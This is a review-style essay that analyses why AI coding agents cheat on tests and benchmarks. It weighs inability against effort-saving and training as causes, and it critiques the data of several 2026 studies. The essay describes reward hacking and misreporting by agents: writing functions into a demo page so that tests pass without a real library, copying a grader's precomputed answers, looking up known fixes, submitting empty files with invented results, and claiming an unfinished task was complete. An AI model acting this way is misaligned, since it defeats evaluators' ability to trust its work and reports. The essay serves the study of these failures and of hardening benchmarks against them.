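Fuller tests can also lead agents to put less effort into whatever the tests don't cover. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) varied whether agents had acceptance tests at all. The three Microsoft researchers asked GitHub's Copilot command-line agent to take an interactive table written for the web framework React and rebuild it as a reusable library for another framework, Angular. The researchers had 222 tests that checked in a browser whether the new table behaved like the original.

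In six runs the agent had no access to these tests. In the other twelve it could run them and see the names of those that failed, but could not read their code. Half of the runs used Claude Opus 4.7 and half used GPT-5.5. The tests were correct, so a proper library would have passed all of them.

A browser can test a library only through a page that uses it, so the tests ran on a demonstration page. Ma and colleagues read the code to check whether that page used the library for row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. In some runs, the agent had instead written one of these functions directly into the page, and the library's own version was unused or missing.

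| Model and access | Runs | Tests passed, of 222 | Runs with a bypassed or missing library function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, no tests | 3 | 165 to 189 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, tests available | 6 | 222 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5, no tests | 3 | 148 to 173 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5, tests available | 6 | 161 to 222 | 5 |

Ma and colleagues confirmed the audit by disabling parts of the libraries. In one GPT-5.5 run, they disabled the library's column-resizing code, but all 29 resizing tests still passed because the page had its own copy. The same change in a Claude run made 12 of the 29 tests fail. In another GPT-5.5 run, the agent produced a single file of 1,758 lines and no library, yet reported in its final message that it had finished the reimplementation.

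Ma and colleagues do not call this reward hacking, because the tests were correct and hidden and the agent found no flaw in them to exploit. The seven runs do qualify under the general definition, because the user had asked for a library that other programs could use. Either way, the tests checked how the table behaved but not where the code for that behaviour was. A test that disables the library and checks that the page stops working would cover the missing requirement, but Ma and colleagues ran that check only after the agents had finished.

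Access to the tests improved what the tests measured. Eleven of the twelve runs with access passed at least 221 tests. The other passed 161, and in that run GPT-5.5 never ran the suite. In four of its six runs with access, Claude passed every test with a library that the page actually used. But in those four runs it wrote no tests of its own and did not prepare the library for publication, though it did both in all three runs without access.

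The comparison between seven runs out of twelve and none out of six is weaker than it looks, because the agents without the tests didn't build demonstration pages and so had nowhere to put a second copy of a function. Ma and colleagues wrote the demonstration pages for those runs and made the pages use the library. These agents could still have left functions out of the library, but none did.

Ability could explain part of the difference between the models. Claude showed it could do the full task. GPT-5.5 never produced a library that passed more than 173 tests, so a page with everything written into it may have been much easier for it to get right. Ma and colleagues think the agents were able to check their own work but not inclined to. However, they did not measure how often GPT-5.5 could build a complete library without a shortcut.

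The instructions seem to have mattered too. Six of the runs with access included a warning to use the tests "as a development aid, not as the goal", and two of those six bypassed the library or left functions out of it. Five of the other six, which had looser instructions, did the same. Both groups had the same tests, so coverage cannot explain the difference. But the instructions differed in several ways besides the warning, and with six runs in each group the difference could be chance.

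## How a task beyond the model's ability could lead to cheating

In Ma and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.5 wrote table functions directly into the demonstration page. It may have been unable to build a complete library, which would have made this loophole its only way to pass, or it may have been able to build one but used the loophole because it was less work. The mismatch explanation covers both possibilities. A low honest solve rate reveals only inability, because a model may solve a long and tedious task nearly every time when no loophole is available.

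Criminologists explain human offending in similar ways. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) applies several of their theories to AI models, without claiming that models feel anything. In Merton's theory (1938), people who accept a shared goal but cannot reach it legitimately turn to illegitimate means. An agent that can't pass its tests honestly is in a similar position. Gottfredson and Hirschi instead blamed low self-control, a preference for quick and easy rewards. Their explanation is closer to the case of an agent taking the easier route. These parallels suggest predictions, but they are not evidence about why agents cheat.

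### Getting stuck and saving work

Some agents turn to loopholes after an honest attempt fails. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding models 20 hard tasks from Linux and two other large open-source projects, and ran each model three times on each task. The agents typically began by working on the problem and searched for the existing fix once they got stuck. They looked first in the project's history, then in the raw storage beneath it, and finally across the rest of the machine. Gui had removed later versions of the code and blocked the network, so he counted attempts to find the fix rather than successes. The agents could read files but not change them, which may have left them stuck more often than in ordinary work.

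Other agents start cheating too early for getting stuck to be the explanation. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 security puzzles that require an agent to recover a hidden piece of text by exploiting a weakness in a program. Cheating mostly meant searching the web for a published solution. It began anywhere from the first steps of a session to the last quarter. When the instructions did not mention cheating, the median starting point was 42% of the way through. An agent that looks up the answer in its first few steps has had little time to get stuck, although it may have judged the puzzle too hard on first reading.

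Training experiments give some support to the idea that models cheat because it takes less effort than honest work. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained small models on maths and coding problems with planted loopholes, then cut the models' written reasoning short at various points and forced an answer. Models that had learned to use a loophole could earn the reward after a small part of their reasoning, while models trained without one needed most of it. Models also took longer to learn loopholes that required more work. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) similarly links exploits by ready-made agents to honest work that is complex relative to the shortcut. But Wang and colleagues chose loopholes that were easy to use, so their results show that models learn easy shortcuts, not that ease is the usual reason for taking one.

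### What happens when the loophole closes

An agent may cheat because it cannot do the task or because cheating is less work. If the loophole is removed, the agent should fail in the first case, but do the work and pass in the second.

*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a June 2026 Cursor study by Jain, allows a rough test of whether models cheat because a task is beyond their ability. Cursor sells a code editor and its own coding model, Composer, so it has a commercial interest in how models rank. Jain had an AI auditor read 731 SWE-bench Pro runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning setting. The auditor judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the known fix, mostly from the web, instead of working it out. When Jain reran the benchmark with the project history removed and nearly all internet access blocked, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

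Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 of the original 87 percentage points. If Opus 4.8 had been unable to solve any of those tasks, its score would have fallen to about 32%. It fell by only 14 points, which suggests that the model could solve roughly three-quarters of the tasks whose answers it had looked up. This estimate assumes the auditor was right, and the model may have remembered some fixes from its training. Still, a 14-point fall is too small for inability to explain most of the lookups.

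Kouremetis and colleagues got a similar result for the same model by changing only its instructions. When the instructions didn't mention cheating, Opus 4.8 passed 19 of the 23 security puzzles and cheated on 11 of those. When told to solve the puzzles legitimately, it passed 20 and cheated on none. Each model attempted each puzzle only once per set of instructions, so chance alone could easily shift a model's total by four. The pattern also holds across the 21 models with valid runs under both sets of instructions. Their cheated passes fell from 75 to 30 and their clean passes rose from 130 to 174, so total passes fell by only one.

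When models are discouraged from taking shortcuts on harder problems, they get fewer answers right and do not derive more of them properly. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested three strong models on competition and research-level problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The shortcut was to guess an answer, or search for it numerically, when the problem called for a derivation. The models answered the problems first normally and then under instructions that discouraged shortcuts and allowed them to give up. Under the strictest instructions, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models gave up on 22.5% of the problems. The share of answers that were both correct and properly derived also fell, from 34.7% to 31.3%.

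On the easier competition mathematics problems alone, however, one version of the instructions raised the share of correct and properly derived answers from 51.9% to 56.2%. The model therefore seems to take shortcuts on the hardest science problems mostly because it can't solve them, but it often takes them to save effort on problems it can solve. Changing the instructions is a weaker test than removing the loophole, though, because instructions can also make a model give up on problems it could have solved.

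### A simple model of the exploit rate

Ability can push the exploit rate in both directions. A more capable model has less need of a loophole but is also better at finding one. A simple formula shows how these effects combine. It is an illustration, and the numbers below are invented:

exploit rate = (1 − s) × e × w.

Here s is the honest solve rate, e is the chance that the model finds a loophole, and w is its willingness to use one it has found. The formula describes the inability version, because only runs that would have failed honestly can end in an exploit. The honest solve rate rises with the model's ability and falls with the task's difficulty. One common way to write this is

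s = 1 / (1 + exp(difficulty − ability)).

Suppose w is 0.5 for every model. A weak model solves 20% of ordinary tasks and finds a loophole 5% of the time, so its exploit rate is 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 2%. The table compares this model with two stronger ones, first on ordinary tasks and then on a harder task with the same loophole.

| Model | e | s, ordinary task | Exploit rate | s, harder task | Exploit rate |
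|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.05 | 0.20 | 2% | 0.01 | 2% |
| Middling | 0.40 | 0.50 | 10% | 0.03 | 19% |
| Strong | 0.90 | 0.95 | 2% | 0.40 | 27% |

On the ordinary task, the middling model cheats most. The weak and strong models rarely cheat, the weak one because it seldom finds the loophole and the strong one because it usually solves the task without it. On the harder task, the strong model fails more often and nearly always finds the loophole, so its cheating rate rises from about 2% to 27%. The weak model's cheating rate barely changes because it was already failing the ordinary task most of the time.

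Two researchers comparing the middling and strong models could therefore reach opposite conclusions, because cheating falls with ability on the ordinary task but rises on the harder one. The rate rises with ability whenever e grows by a larger factor than 1 − s shrinks. On the ordinary task, e roughly doubles from the middling model to the strong one, but 1 − s falls to a tenth, so the rate drops. If developers keep replacing old benchmarks with harder ones, the newest models may appear to cheat more and more, even if they would cheat less than older models on the old tasks.

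The effort version needs one more term. Let c be the share of solvable runs in which the model would still prefer the loophole because it is less work. The exploit rate becomes

(1 − s + s × c) × e × w.

If c is 0.5, the strong model's rate on the ordinary task rises from about 2% to 24%, although it could solve 95% of the tasks honestly. The weak model's rate stays near 2%. A high honest solve rate therefore does little to prevent cheating when loopholes save a lot of work.

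There is some direct evidence that e rises with ability. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained models of several sizes on programming problems, using the same faulty tests as the reward. A model with 1.5 billion parameters ended up hacking 8% of the time, while models with 7 or 8 billion did so 45% to 50% of the time. Finding a loophole can also take exploration. In an experiment from *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, three models played ten games of Wordle in a row, with the solution hidden in a file. They often needed several games to find it, but once they had used it, they nearly always did so again. A short test could therefore record a low exploit rate for a model that would cheat regularly in longer use.

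A model's willingness to cheat is probably not fixed. Ozer and Nti described workplace dilemmas to seven models and asked whether they would take a shortcut. Answering as themselves, the models chose the shortcut in one of 700 cases. When the prompt told them to assume human-like impulses such as stress and self-preservation, they chose it in 64 of 700. The models only said what they would do, and an agent at work may behave differently.

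The formula also assumes that e and w don't depend on s, although a model might be more willing to cheat when it has no chance of succeeding honestly. Because e and w are hard to measure, almost any pattern of exploit rates across models can fit the formula after the fact. The formula makes testable predictions only if researchers measure at least some of its terms separately.

### Weak and strong models on hard puzzles

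If loopholes take skill to find, the formula predicts that no weak model should have a high exploit rate. One evaluation tested about 80 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 250 hard Python puzzles. Each puzzle is a function that checks an answer, and the model must write code that produces an answer the function accepts. The models could read the checking function, but fooling it took some knowledge of Python, such as how to create an object that counts as equal to everything. Each model made ten attempts at each puzzle, and a program flagged the exploits.

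No model combined a low honest solve rate with a high exploit rate. Most models hardly cheated, and about 10 to 15 accounted for nearly all of the exploits. The heaviest cheaters were among the most capable models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for which exploits made up more than 10% of the apparent solutions. This fits the idea that weak models seldom find loopholes. But some models with moderate to good solve rates, such as Qwen3-Coder-480B and Mistral Large, had exploit rates near zero, even though they failed many puzzles and so had a reason to cheat. Models of similar ability found exploits, so these models either didn't think of them or were less willing to use them.

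Ren and colleagues found the opposite relation between ability and cheating. They measured how often a model had taken a shortcut on problems it had failed to solve honestly. This rate corresponds roughly to e × w, because it leaves out the problems solved honestly. It fell as accuracy rose (r = −0.86), from 64% for GPT-4.1, the weakest model, to 24% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The kind of loophole could explain the difference. Any model can guess an answer to a physics problem, so e is high even for weak models and cannot rise much with ability. Using the shortcut successfully is harder. GPT-4.1's shortcuts led to a correct answer only 7% of the time, while stronger models' shortcuts did so more often. By contrast, fooling a Python function takes skill from the start, so weak models seldom manage it. Whether cheating rises or falls with ability may therefore depend on how hard the loophole is to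 find.

Difficulty alone did not predict how often models took shortcuts across the science benchmarks either. The rate rose from 2.2% on easy problems to 28.3% on competition problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. But PHYBench, one of the hardest benchmarks, had the lowest rate of the competition and expert sets, at 16%, compared with 42% for the mathematics part of Humanity's Last Exam. Ren and colleagues suggest this may be because whole-number answers are easier to guess and check than the formulas PHYBench asks for. Within each benchmark, however, models took fewer shortcuts on easier problems. The AI judges missed 39% of the shortcuts that human experts identified, so the true rates are probably higher.

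### Larger gains for newer models

Jain's study measured how much higher models score when they can access the answers. The table shows some of the scores on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of real bugs in several programming languages. The last column gives the gain as a share of the tasks the model failed when the answers were blocked. The words in brackets are settings for how much a model reasons before it acts.

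| Model | Score, answers blocked | Score, answers available | Failures turned into passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.06% | 76.33% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 80.47% | 84.80% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 82.03% | 91.16% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (low) | 74.36% | 79.51% | 20% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 74.40% | 77.80% | 13% |
| Composer 2.5 | 71.60% | 79.15% | 27% |

Each newer Claude Opus model solved more tasks honestly, yet gained more from access to the answers. Since the newer models needed the answers less, they must have become better at finding them, more willing to use them, or both. OpenAI's models did not show the same increase. Some of the gains may be legitimate, because blocking the web also removed access to ordinary documentation.

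Access to the answers raised Opus 4.6's score on SWE-bench Pro by less than one point, Opus 4.8's by 14.1 and Composer 2.5's by 20.7, the largest gain in the study. With the answers blocked, Composer failed 46% of the tasks and Opus 4.8 failed 27%, so Composer had more failures to turn into passes. Access turned about 45% of Composer's failures into passes and about 52% of Opus 4.8's. Under the formula, Composer's larger gain would be due to its lower honest solve rate, not to a greater tendency to cheat. Composer is Cursor's own model and had the worst result on the headline measure, so there is little reason to suspect that the company shaped the result in its favour.

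Measuring score inflation misses almost all cheating done to save effort. If a model looks up a fix that it could have written itself, it passes either way and its score does not change. Opus 4.8 could therefore retrieve most of its successful fixes on SWE-bench Pro and still lose only 14 points when Jain blocked access to the answers.

### Why the trends disagree

Other comparisons disagree on whether stronger models cheat less. Zhao and colleagues found smaller pass-rate gaps in stronger models, and Gabor and colleagues found less hacking in models that solved more problems, though they could not rule out that the hacking had moved to harder tasks. By contrast, METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR was trying to estimate the length of the tasks the model could complete half the time, measured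 by how long they take a person. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

When METR excluded the runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat, it had no data left for several of the long tasks that most affected the estimate, so the model must have attempted to cheat in every run on those tasks. This would be expected if models cheat more on tasks beyond their ability, but longer tasks may also contain more loopholes. METR also cautions that the wording of prompts and instructions can change how often models cheat.

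Several studies find no clear trend. Kouremetis and colleagues saw no systematic relationship between a model's solve rate and how often it tried to cheat. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a July 2026 post by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), every model attempted to cheat on security tasks at least some of the time, but the frequency of attempts did not rise or fall with capability. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares several of the conflicting results and calls them mixed.

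*Hack-Verifiable Environments* reports how often 12 models hacked across 21 games and how often each won when it did not hack. Hack rate and win rate are weakly correlated (r ≈ 0.3), and the correlation nearly disappears without the weakest model, gemma-4-31b-it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5.1 won similar shares of their games without hacking (58% and 57%), but Claude hacked in 10% of its three-game sessions and GLM in 26%.

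All of these results fit the formula, but they also fit the idea that training determines how much a model cheats. Models from different companies, and successive models from the same company, differ in training as well as ability. AISI attributes much of the variation in its results to training. Gui gave every model the same tools and instructions, and regards searching for existing fixes as a shortcut that models learned from training tasks with leaked answers.

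Comparing successive models from one family reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. On Ren and colleagues' science problems, the rate of shortcuts fell from 50.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 20.4% for Opus 4.7, then rose to 35.2% for Opus 4.8, which was also less accurate than Opus 4.7. The GPT and Gemini families improved steadily on both measures. The comparison can't show whether Opus 4.8 took more shortcuts because it could solve fewer problems without them or because a change in training made it more likely to take them.

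The 80-model evaluation suggests that training may affect how often models cheat. In every model family with both reasoning and non-reasoning versions, the version trained to reason at length before answering produced from 2 to nearly 23 times as many exploits as the other. The non-reasoning Phi-4 produced 5 exploits, while Phi-4-reasoning produced 102. Reasoning gives a model more time to find an exploit, but this training also often rewards passing tests, which could make the model more willing to cheat.

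At its three lower reasoning settings, Opus 4.8 turned 18% to 20% of its failures on SWE-bench Multilingual into passes when the answers were available. At the top two settings, it turned 42% and 51% into passes. Training cannot explain this increase, because the model was the same throughout. It also solved more tasks honestly at the top two settings, so extra thinking seems to have helped it find answers as well as write fixes. But this means the extra thinking changed both the need for a loophole and the chance of finding one. To isolate the effect of need, an experiment would have to make only the honest work harder while keeping the model, its settings and the loophole the same.

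## What changed when tasks got harder and the loopholes stayed

The *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which Kunvar Thaman presented at ICML in 2026, comes close to this design. Each task has a standard version and a hard version. Thaman reports that the hard version takes more work to solve honestly but has the same loopholes. All 13 models cheated more often on the hard versions, as the mismatch explanation predicts. However, the two versions differ in more than the amount of work, and many of the published rates could not have come from the number of runs Thaman describes.

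### Standard and hard versions of the same tasks

The benchmark has four families of tasks: building a data pipeline, finding the cause of a fault in server logs, speeding up a program, and rebuilding a damaged dataset. Each family has six steps, which an agent can attempt separately or in a chain. The agent has a command line and Python but no internet access, and it gets 15 minutes per task. Its instructions do not mention cheating.

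A program outside the agent's reach recomputes the correct answer to decide whether the agent succeeded. A set of fixed rules searches the log of each run for exploits. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs and 50 unflagged ones, and disagreed with the rules on only three, all of them flagged.

In one of the log tasks, solving it honestly takes about eight tool calls (commands or scripts the agent runs). OpenAI's o3 instead found a file of the grader's precomputed answers and copied them in two calls. This run counts as both a success and an exploit.

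The hard versions have two to ten times as much data and tighter limits on time and memory, among other changes. The median number of tool calls in a successful honest run rose from 12 to 23. The table covers seven of the 13 models, all of which date from 2024 or 2025.

| Model | Success rate | Exploit rate, standard | Exploit rate, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
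| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |

Averaged over all 13 models, the exploit rate doubled from 4.6% to 9.2%. Thaman acknowledges that a rise from zero to 1% or 2% is not significant for a single model, and relies instead on the rate having risen for every model. If each model's rate had been equally likely to rise or fall, all 13 would rise about once in 8,000 tries. But the models all faced the same tasks, so a few unusually tempting hard tasks could have raised the rate for all of them.

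Difficulty does not explain why some models cheat so much more than others. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 succeeded about equally often, but o3 used an exploit in 11.8% of standard runs and Opus in none, even though Opus failed more than a tenth of its runs and could have gained from cheating. The tasks may have been harder for o3 than its success rate suggests, because some of its successes came from exploits and its solve rate without them could be as low as 76%. But GPT-4o failed a fifth of the tasks and cheated in fewer than 1% of its runs. Harder tasks seem to make a given model cheat more, but its baseline rate of cheating seems to depend on something else, possibly training.

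A higher failure rate may not account for the whole rise either. Under the simple formula for the exploit rate, a model's exploit rate would rise in proportion to its failure rate if harder tasks only made it fail more often. DeepSeek-V3 failed 22% of the standard tasks, so failing every hard task would have multiplied its exploit rate by only 4.5, but the reported rate rose 6.5-fold. The model may also have become more willing to cheat, the loopholes may have become easier to find, or the difference may be chance, since 0.6% represents only one or two runs.

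Thaman does not report success rates on the hard versions. The number of tool calls shows that solving the tasks honestly took more effort, but not how often the models were unable to do so. The result therefore can't distinguish models that cheated because they could not do the task from models that cheated to save effort.

### Closing the loopholes

Thaman also ran the reverse test, keeping the tasks the same and closing the loopholes. The hardened environment removed the grader's files from the agent's reach, protected the grading program, checked that the agent had carried out each step, and randomised file names or intermediate results. Each measure alone reduced the exploit rate from 6.5% to between 3.8% and 5.2%, and all four together reduced it to 0.8%. The success rate hardly changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%.

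The agents may have been able to do most of the work all along, as in Jain's rerun of SWE-bench Pro with the answers blocked. In the log task, o3 solved the problem honestly once the file of answers was gone.

But many exploits may never have counted as successes. In a task that required training a model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the visible checker, worked out that it never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with invented results. The submission passed the visible checks but would fail when the grader recomputed the results. Closing that loophole would lower the exploit rate without changing the success rate, whether or not the agent could train the model. Thaman does not say how many exploits led to a success.

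These figures suggest that hardening is well worth doing, since it removed most of the cheating with almost no drawbacks. They are weaker evidence about what causes the cheating, because both explanations predict that it falls when the loopholes close.

### The jump at the fifth step

When agents worked through a chain of steps, exploit rates were low for chains of one or two steps, rose moderately up to four, then rose sharply at five and levelled off. Thaman attributes the jump to agents losing the ability to check their own work. An agent can check the first four steps, for instance by counting rows or comparing a file with the required format. The fifth step is the first that the grader judges by something the agent can't see, which in the data pipeline is the trained model's performance on withheld data. An agent that can't tell whether its honest work is good enough may be more likely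 to take a shortcut.

If this is right, uncertainty about success matters as well as difficulty. An agent that can do the fifth step might still cheat because it has no way to confirm that it succeeded.

The evidence is thin, however. Each model attempted only five chains of each length, or 65 chains per length across all 13 models. The average exploit rate at length five was 8.1%, or about five of the 65 chains. Thaman says the jump appeared in all four families, but five chains per model are barely enough to cover each family once. Longer chains also give an agent more opportunities to cheat. An agent with a constant 1% chance of cheating at each step would cheat in about 5% of five-step chains.

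Results from the steps attempted separately would be a better test. If being unable to check the work causes cheating, the fifth and sixth steps should have higher exploit rates than the first four, even when the agent attempts each step alone. Thaman ran the steps this way but reports the results by family, not by step.

### Other changes in the hard versions

A clean test of difficulty would change only how much work an honest solution takes. The hard versions also added decoys, inputs designed to cause errors, stricter output formats and more hidden checks, several of which could raise the exploit rate by themselves.

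The decoys matter most because they may add loopholes. Thaman does not define "decoy" but, when describing the hardened environment, groups decoys with cached answers and leftover grader files as information the agent should not reach. If the decoys in the hard versions are like this, those versions have more loopholes, contrary to the claim that the loopholes stayed the same. An agent searching through more data would also be more likely to open such a file by accident, and the rules count reading the grader's files as an exploit.

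Tighter time limits favour a shortcut that takes two tool calls over honest work that takes 20, even if each part of the work is as easy as before. More hidden checks leave the agent able to see a smaller share of what the grader will test, so a change in coverage could also explain part of the rise. Giving agents ten times as much data and changing nothing else would have been more informative.

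### Rates that the sample can't produce

A more basic problem is that the published exploit rates don't match the number of observations. Each model attempted ten instances of each task family, and each instance has six steps, which makes 60 observations per family. A model's exploit rate in a family should therefore be zero or a multiple of one in 60, which is about 1.7%. None of the 44 non-zero family rates that Thaman reports is such a multiple. For four of the models, every family rate lies between 0.3% and 1.2%, which is above zero but below the rate for a single exploit.

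A larger sample than the one described could explain this, since a rate of 0.3% requires at least 286 observations. But the reported confidence interval for the effect of hardening implies roughly 250 observations per model in each condition, which is close to the 240 expected from four families of 60 and far too few for a single family to have 286. The rates could also be weighted or adjusted, although Thaman describes them as totals across instances.

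Other figures are also inconsistent. The exploit rates of the 13 models average 4.6%, but the comparison with the hardened environment uses a starting rate of 6.5%, even though the success rates in both places are about 83%. Thaman also describes the appendix's excerpts of the models' reasoning as verbatim, but labels them "synthetic reconstructions" in the appendix itself.

Because of these discrepancies, the sizes of the increases and the significance tests that depend on them can't be relied on until other researchers can examine the run logs, which Thaman has promised to release. The main result may still be right, but the claim that difficulty raises cheating needs support from other experiments.

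### Five levels of difficulty in text games

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* has a simpler design. Five models played three text games, each at five levels of difficulty. In Wordle, where the player guesses a five-letter word, the limit on guesses fell from six to two. In the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, the stack grew from three disks to seven. In the 15-puzzle, where the player slides numbered tiles into order, the board was shuffled with five random moves at the easiest level and 50 at the hardest.

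Every level had the same two kinds of loophole. The agent could find a file containing the solution, or it could read the game's code and exploit a bug in it. Software recorded both, so the results did not depend on a judge's opinion of the agent's behaviour.

For most models and games, the hack rate rose steadily with difficulty. Each model played each game ten times at each level, so one run changes a rate by 10 percentage points, and the standard error can be as large as 16 points. The individual curves are therefore rough, and the main evidence is that most of them rise.

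The games make honest play harder in different ways. In the Tower of Hanoi, going from three disks to seven raises the minimum number of moves from seven to 127, but the same simple procedure solves both, so much of the added difficulty is extra work. In Wordle, two guesses are usually too few even for an excellent player, so the task is closer to one the agent can't do. Most models hacked more often when either kind of game got harder, so inability and effort may both contribute. The games don't separate these causes cleanly, because a model can lose its place in a long sequence of moves, and the bug that lets a player ignore the Tower of Hanoi's rules saves more moves as disks are added.

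The researchers also kept Wordle the same and made cheating harder over six levels, from telling the agent where the solution file was to encrypting it and burying it among other files. Each model played 30 games per level. The hack rate fell as the file became harder to find. Two models, Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5, read the file every time when the prompt gave its location and never at any other level. Both were willing to use the file when they knew where it was, so a low exploit rate for these models shows only that they did not find it.

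By contrast, verbal pressure made little difference. Some prompts warned the model that it would be punished for losing, or replaced by another model if it failed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked slightly less under such warnings. Difficulty seems to affect hacking more than high stakes alone do, at least when the stakes exist only in the prompt.

However, these tasks are games rather than coding problems, with no specification or test suite, so we cannot tell from them whether fuller tests would have reduced the hacking. The leaderboard prompts also did not forbid reading other files, and an agent might open one out of curiosity.

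### The same planted answer in 89 real tasks

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) applied the method to 89 coding and command-line tasks. Each task gained a folder containing the reference solution and the tests, with a note describing the contents. Software recorded any access to the files. The loophole was therefore nearly identical in every task and took no skill to use.

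Each task's difficulty was the average time the models took to solve it honestly. Forty tasks took up to five minutes and 27 took between five and 15 minutes. The remaining 22 took longer, or no model solved them. The hack rate, averaged over five agents, was higher on the harder tasks. These runs included a general warning to avoid unintended solutions, but Kimi K3 still hacked in 12% of its runs, Claude Opus 5 in 17% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 60%.

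For coding agents, this is probably better evidence than the comparison of standard and hard versions, because the loophole stayed the same and detecting its use required no judgement. But unlike the games, which had one task at several levels of difficulty, this experiment used tasks that differ in many ways besides difficulty. Solving time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. The hard group includes compiling a large program and training a text classifier, which can take a long time to run without being hard for the agent.

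Difficulty also affects whether models learn to hack during training. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), researchers trained a model on sets of coding problems of different difficulty and tested it on the same problems each time. Without monitoring, every training run on the hardest set produced a model that hacked, compared with 60% of runs on the easiest set, where the model could already solve 49% of the problems.

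The proposed reason is that easy problems let the model earn reward for correct programs, which reinforces honest work before the model comes to rely on the loophole. Doubling the length of training on the easy set changed the results only slightly, so the easier problems probably did more than delay the hacking. This mechanism differs from an agent using a loophole because it is stuck. It suggests that a mismatch between task difficulty and model capability during training can make a model more likely to hack on other problems later.

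### Searching for answers that were not there

No answer was available to the models in Gui's 20 open-source tasks, so the experiment measured only whether they looked for one. Because the setting was the same for every task, differences between tasks could not come from some answers being easier to find.

The attempts were concentrated on certain tasks. None of the eight main models looked for the answer when the task was to correct an email address in a copyright notice or add a file-type label for an image format, but seven did on a task about debugging information in the LLVM compiler. Gui concludes that difficulty triggers the attempts.

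A simple correction to an email address is obviously easier than most compiler work, so the conclusion is plausible at the extremes. The measure of difficulty is poor, however. Gui uses the spread of the rewards that models earned over repeated runs and treats a wider spread as a sign of a harder task. Suppose a run earns 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and the probability of passing is p. The standard deviation of the reward is then

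√(p(1 − p)).

This is largest when p is one half, and it falls to zero at both ends.

| Probability of passing | Standard deviation of the reward |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 |

A task that models nearly always solve therefore has the same spread as one that they nearly always fail. Gui chose tasks that models solve only some of the time because, he explains, tasks with a narrow spread are either always solved or always failed. Among the chosen tasks, a wider spread means a harder task only if models pass every task at least half the time. Some of Gui's spreads exceed 1, so the rewards must cover a wider range than 0 to 1, but any reward with two possible values has the same problem.

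Selecting tasks by spread also tends to exclude the most informative ones, those with an honest solve rate close to zero, where Mismatch predicts the most cheating. The average reward for each task would have been a better measure of difficulty, and Gui's runs could have supplied it.

Gui tested Claude Opus 4.8 separately and found only one suspicious search, which was probably legitimate because the task was to repair a build system. He infers that recent Claude models no longer have the problem. But Jain found that the same model often retrieved known fixes on SWE-bench Pro. The model may look for answers mainly when the internet is available, or the agent software and reasoning settings may explain the difference, so a clean result in one environment is weak evidence about how a model will behave in another.

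### Whether agents fail before they cheat

If difficulty causes cheating because agents get stuck, failed attempts should usually come before the exploit. Gui describes this order as typical, but one of his two detailed examples does not follow it. GLM-5.3-flash, asked to repair a video decoder, recalled that the project had already published a fix and tried to download it before trying to write one itself. It worked out a fix from the code only after every search had failed.

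In one *CheatBench* task (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein for a manager who was assessing its ability. After a checking tool rejected seven of its designs, it found a colleague's submission, wrote that it should not look, and opened the submission in the next step. *CheatBench* combines demanding tasks with planted opportunities to cheat but does not vary task difficulty, which Phan and colleagues list among the factors still worth investigating.

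Kouremetis and colleagues saw early cheating on security puzzles, and larger counts show the same pattern. In the 89 terminal tasks, half of the first hacks came in the first quarter of the run. Roth and colleagues say this figure is based on 160 runs, but their results list only 113 runs with a hack under that prompt, so the exact proportion is uncertain.

*Truthgate* (2026) directly tested whether repeated failure precedes cheating, using coding tasks in which one test contradicted the specification. The researchers compared 55 runs in which an agent cheated with 305 in which it did not. The number of consecutive failed test runs beforehand predicted cheating no better than chance. The median cheat came on the agent's fourth turn. In 16 of the 55 runs, the agent cheated by writing a special case into the first version of its program, before running any tests.

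The researchers planned this analysis after the experiment, and the tasks were unusual because an agent that reads a contradictory test can see, without trying, that honest work will not pass. On an ordinary hard task, an agent may have to try before it knows whether it can succeed. Early cheating therefore does not rule out mismatch, but it counts against the idea that agents usually cheat only after running out of honest options.

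## Tasks that no honest solution can pass

Impossible tasks, such as the contradictory ones in *Truthgate*, are the extreme case of mismatch, because the honest solve rate is zero for every model, however capable. In the simple formula for the exploit rate, setting s to zero leaves

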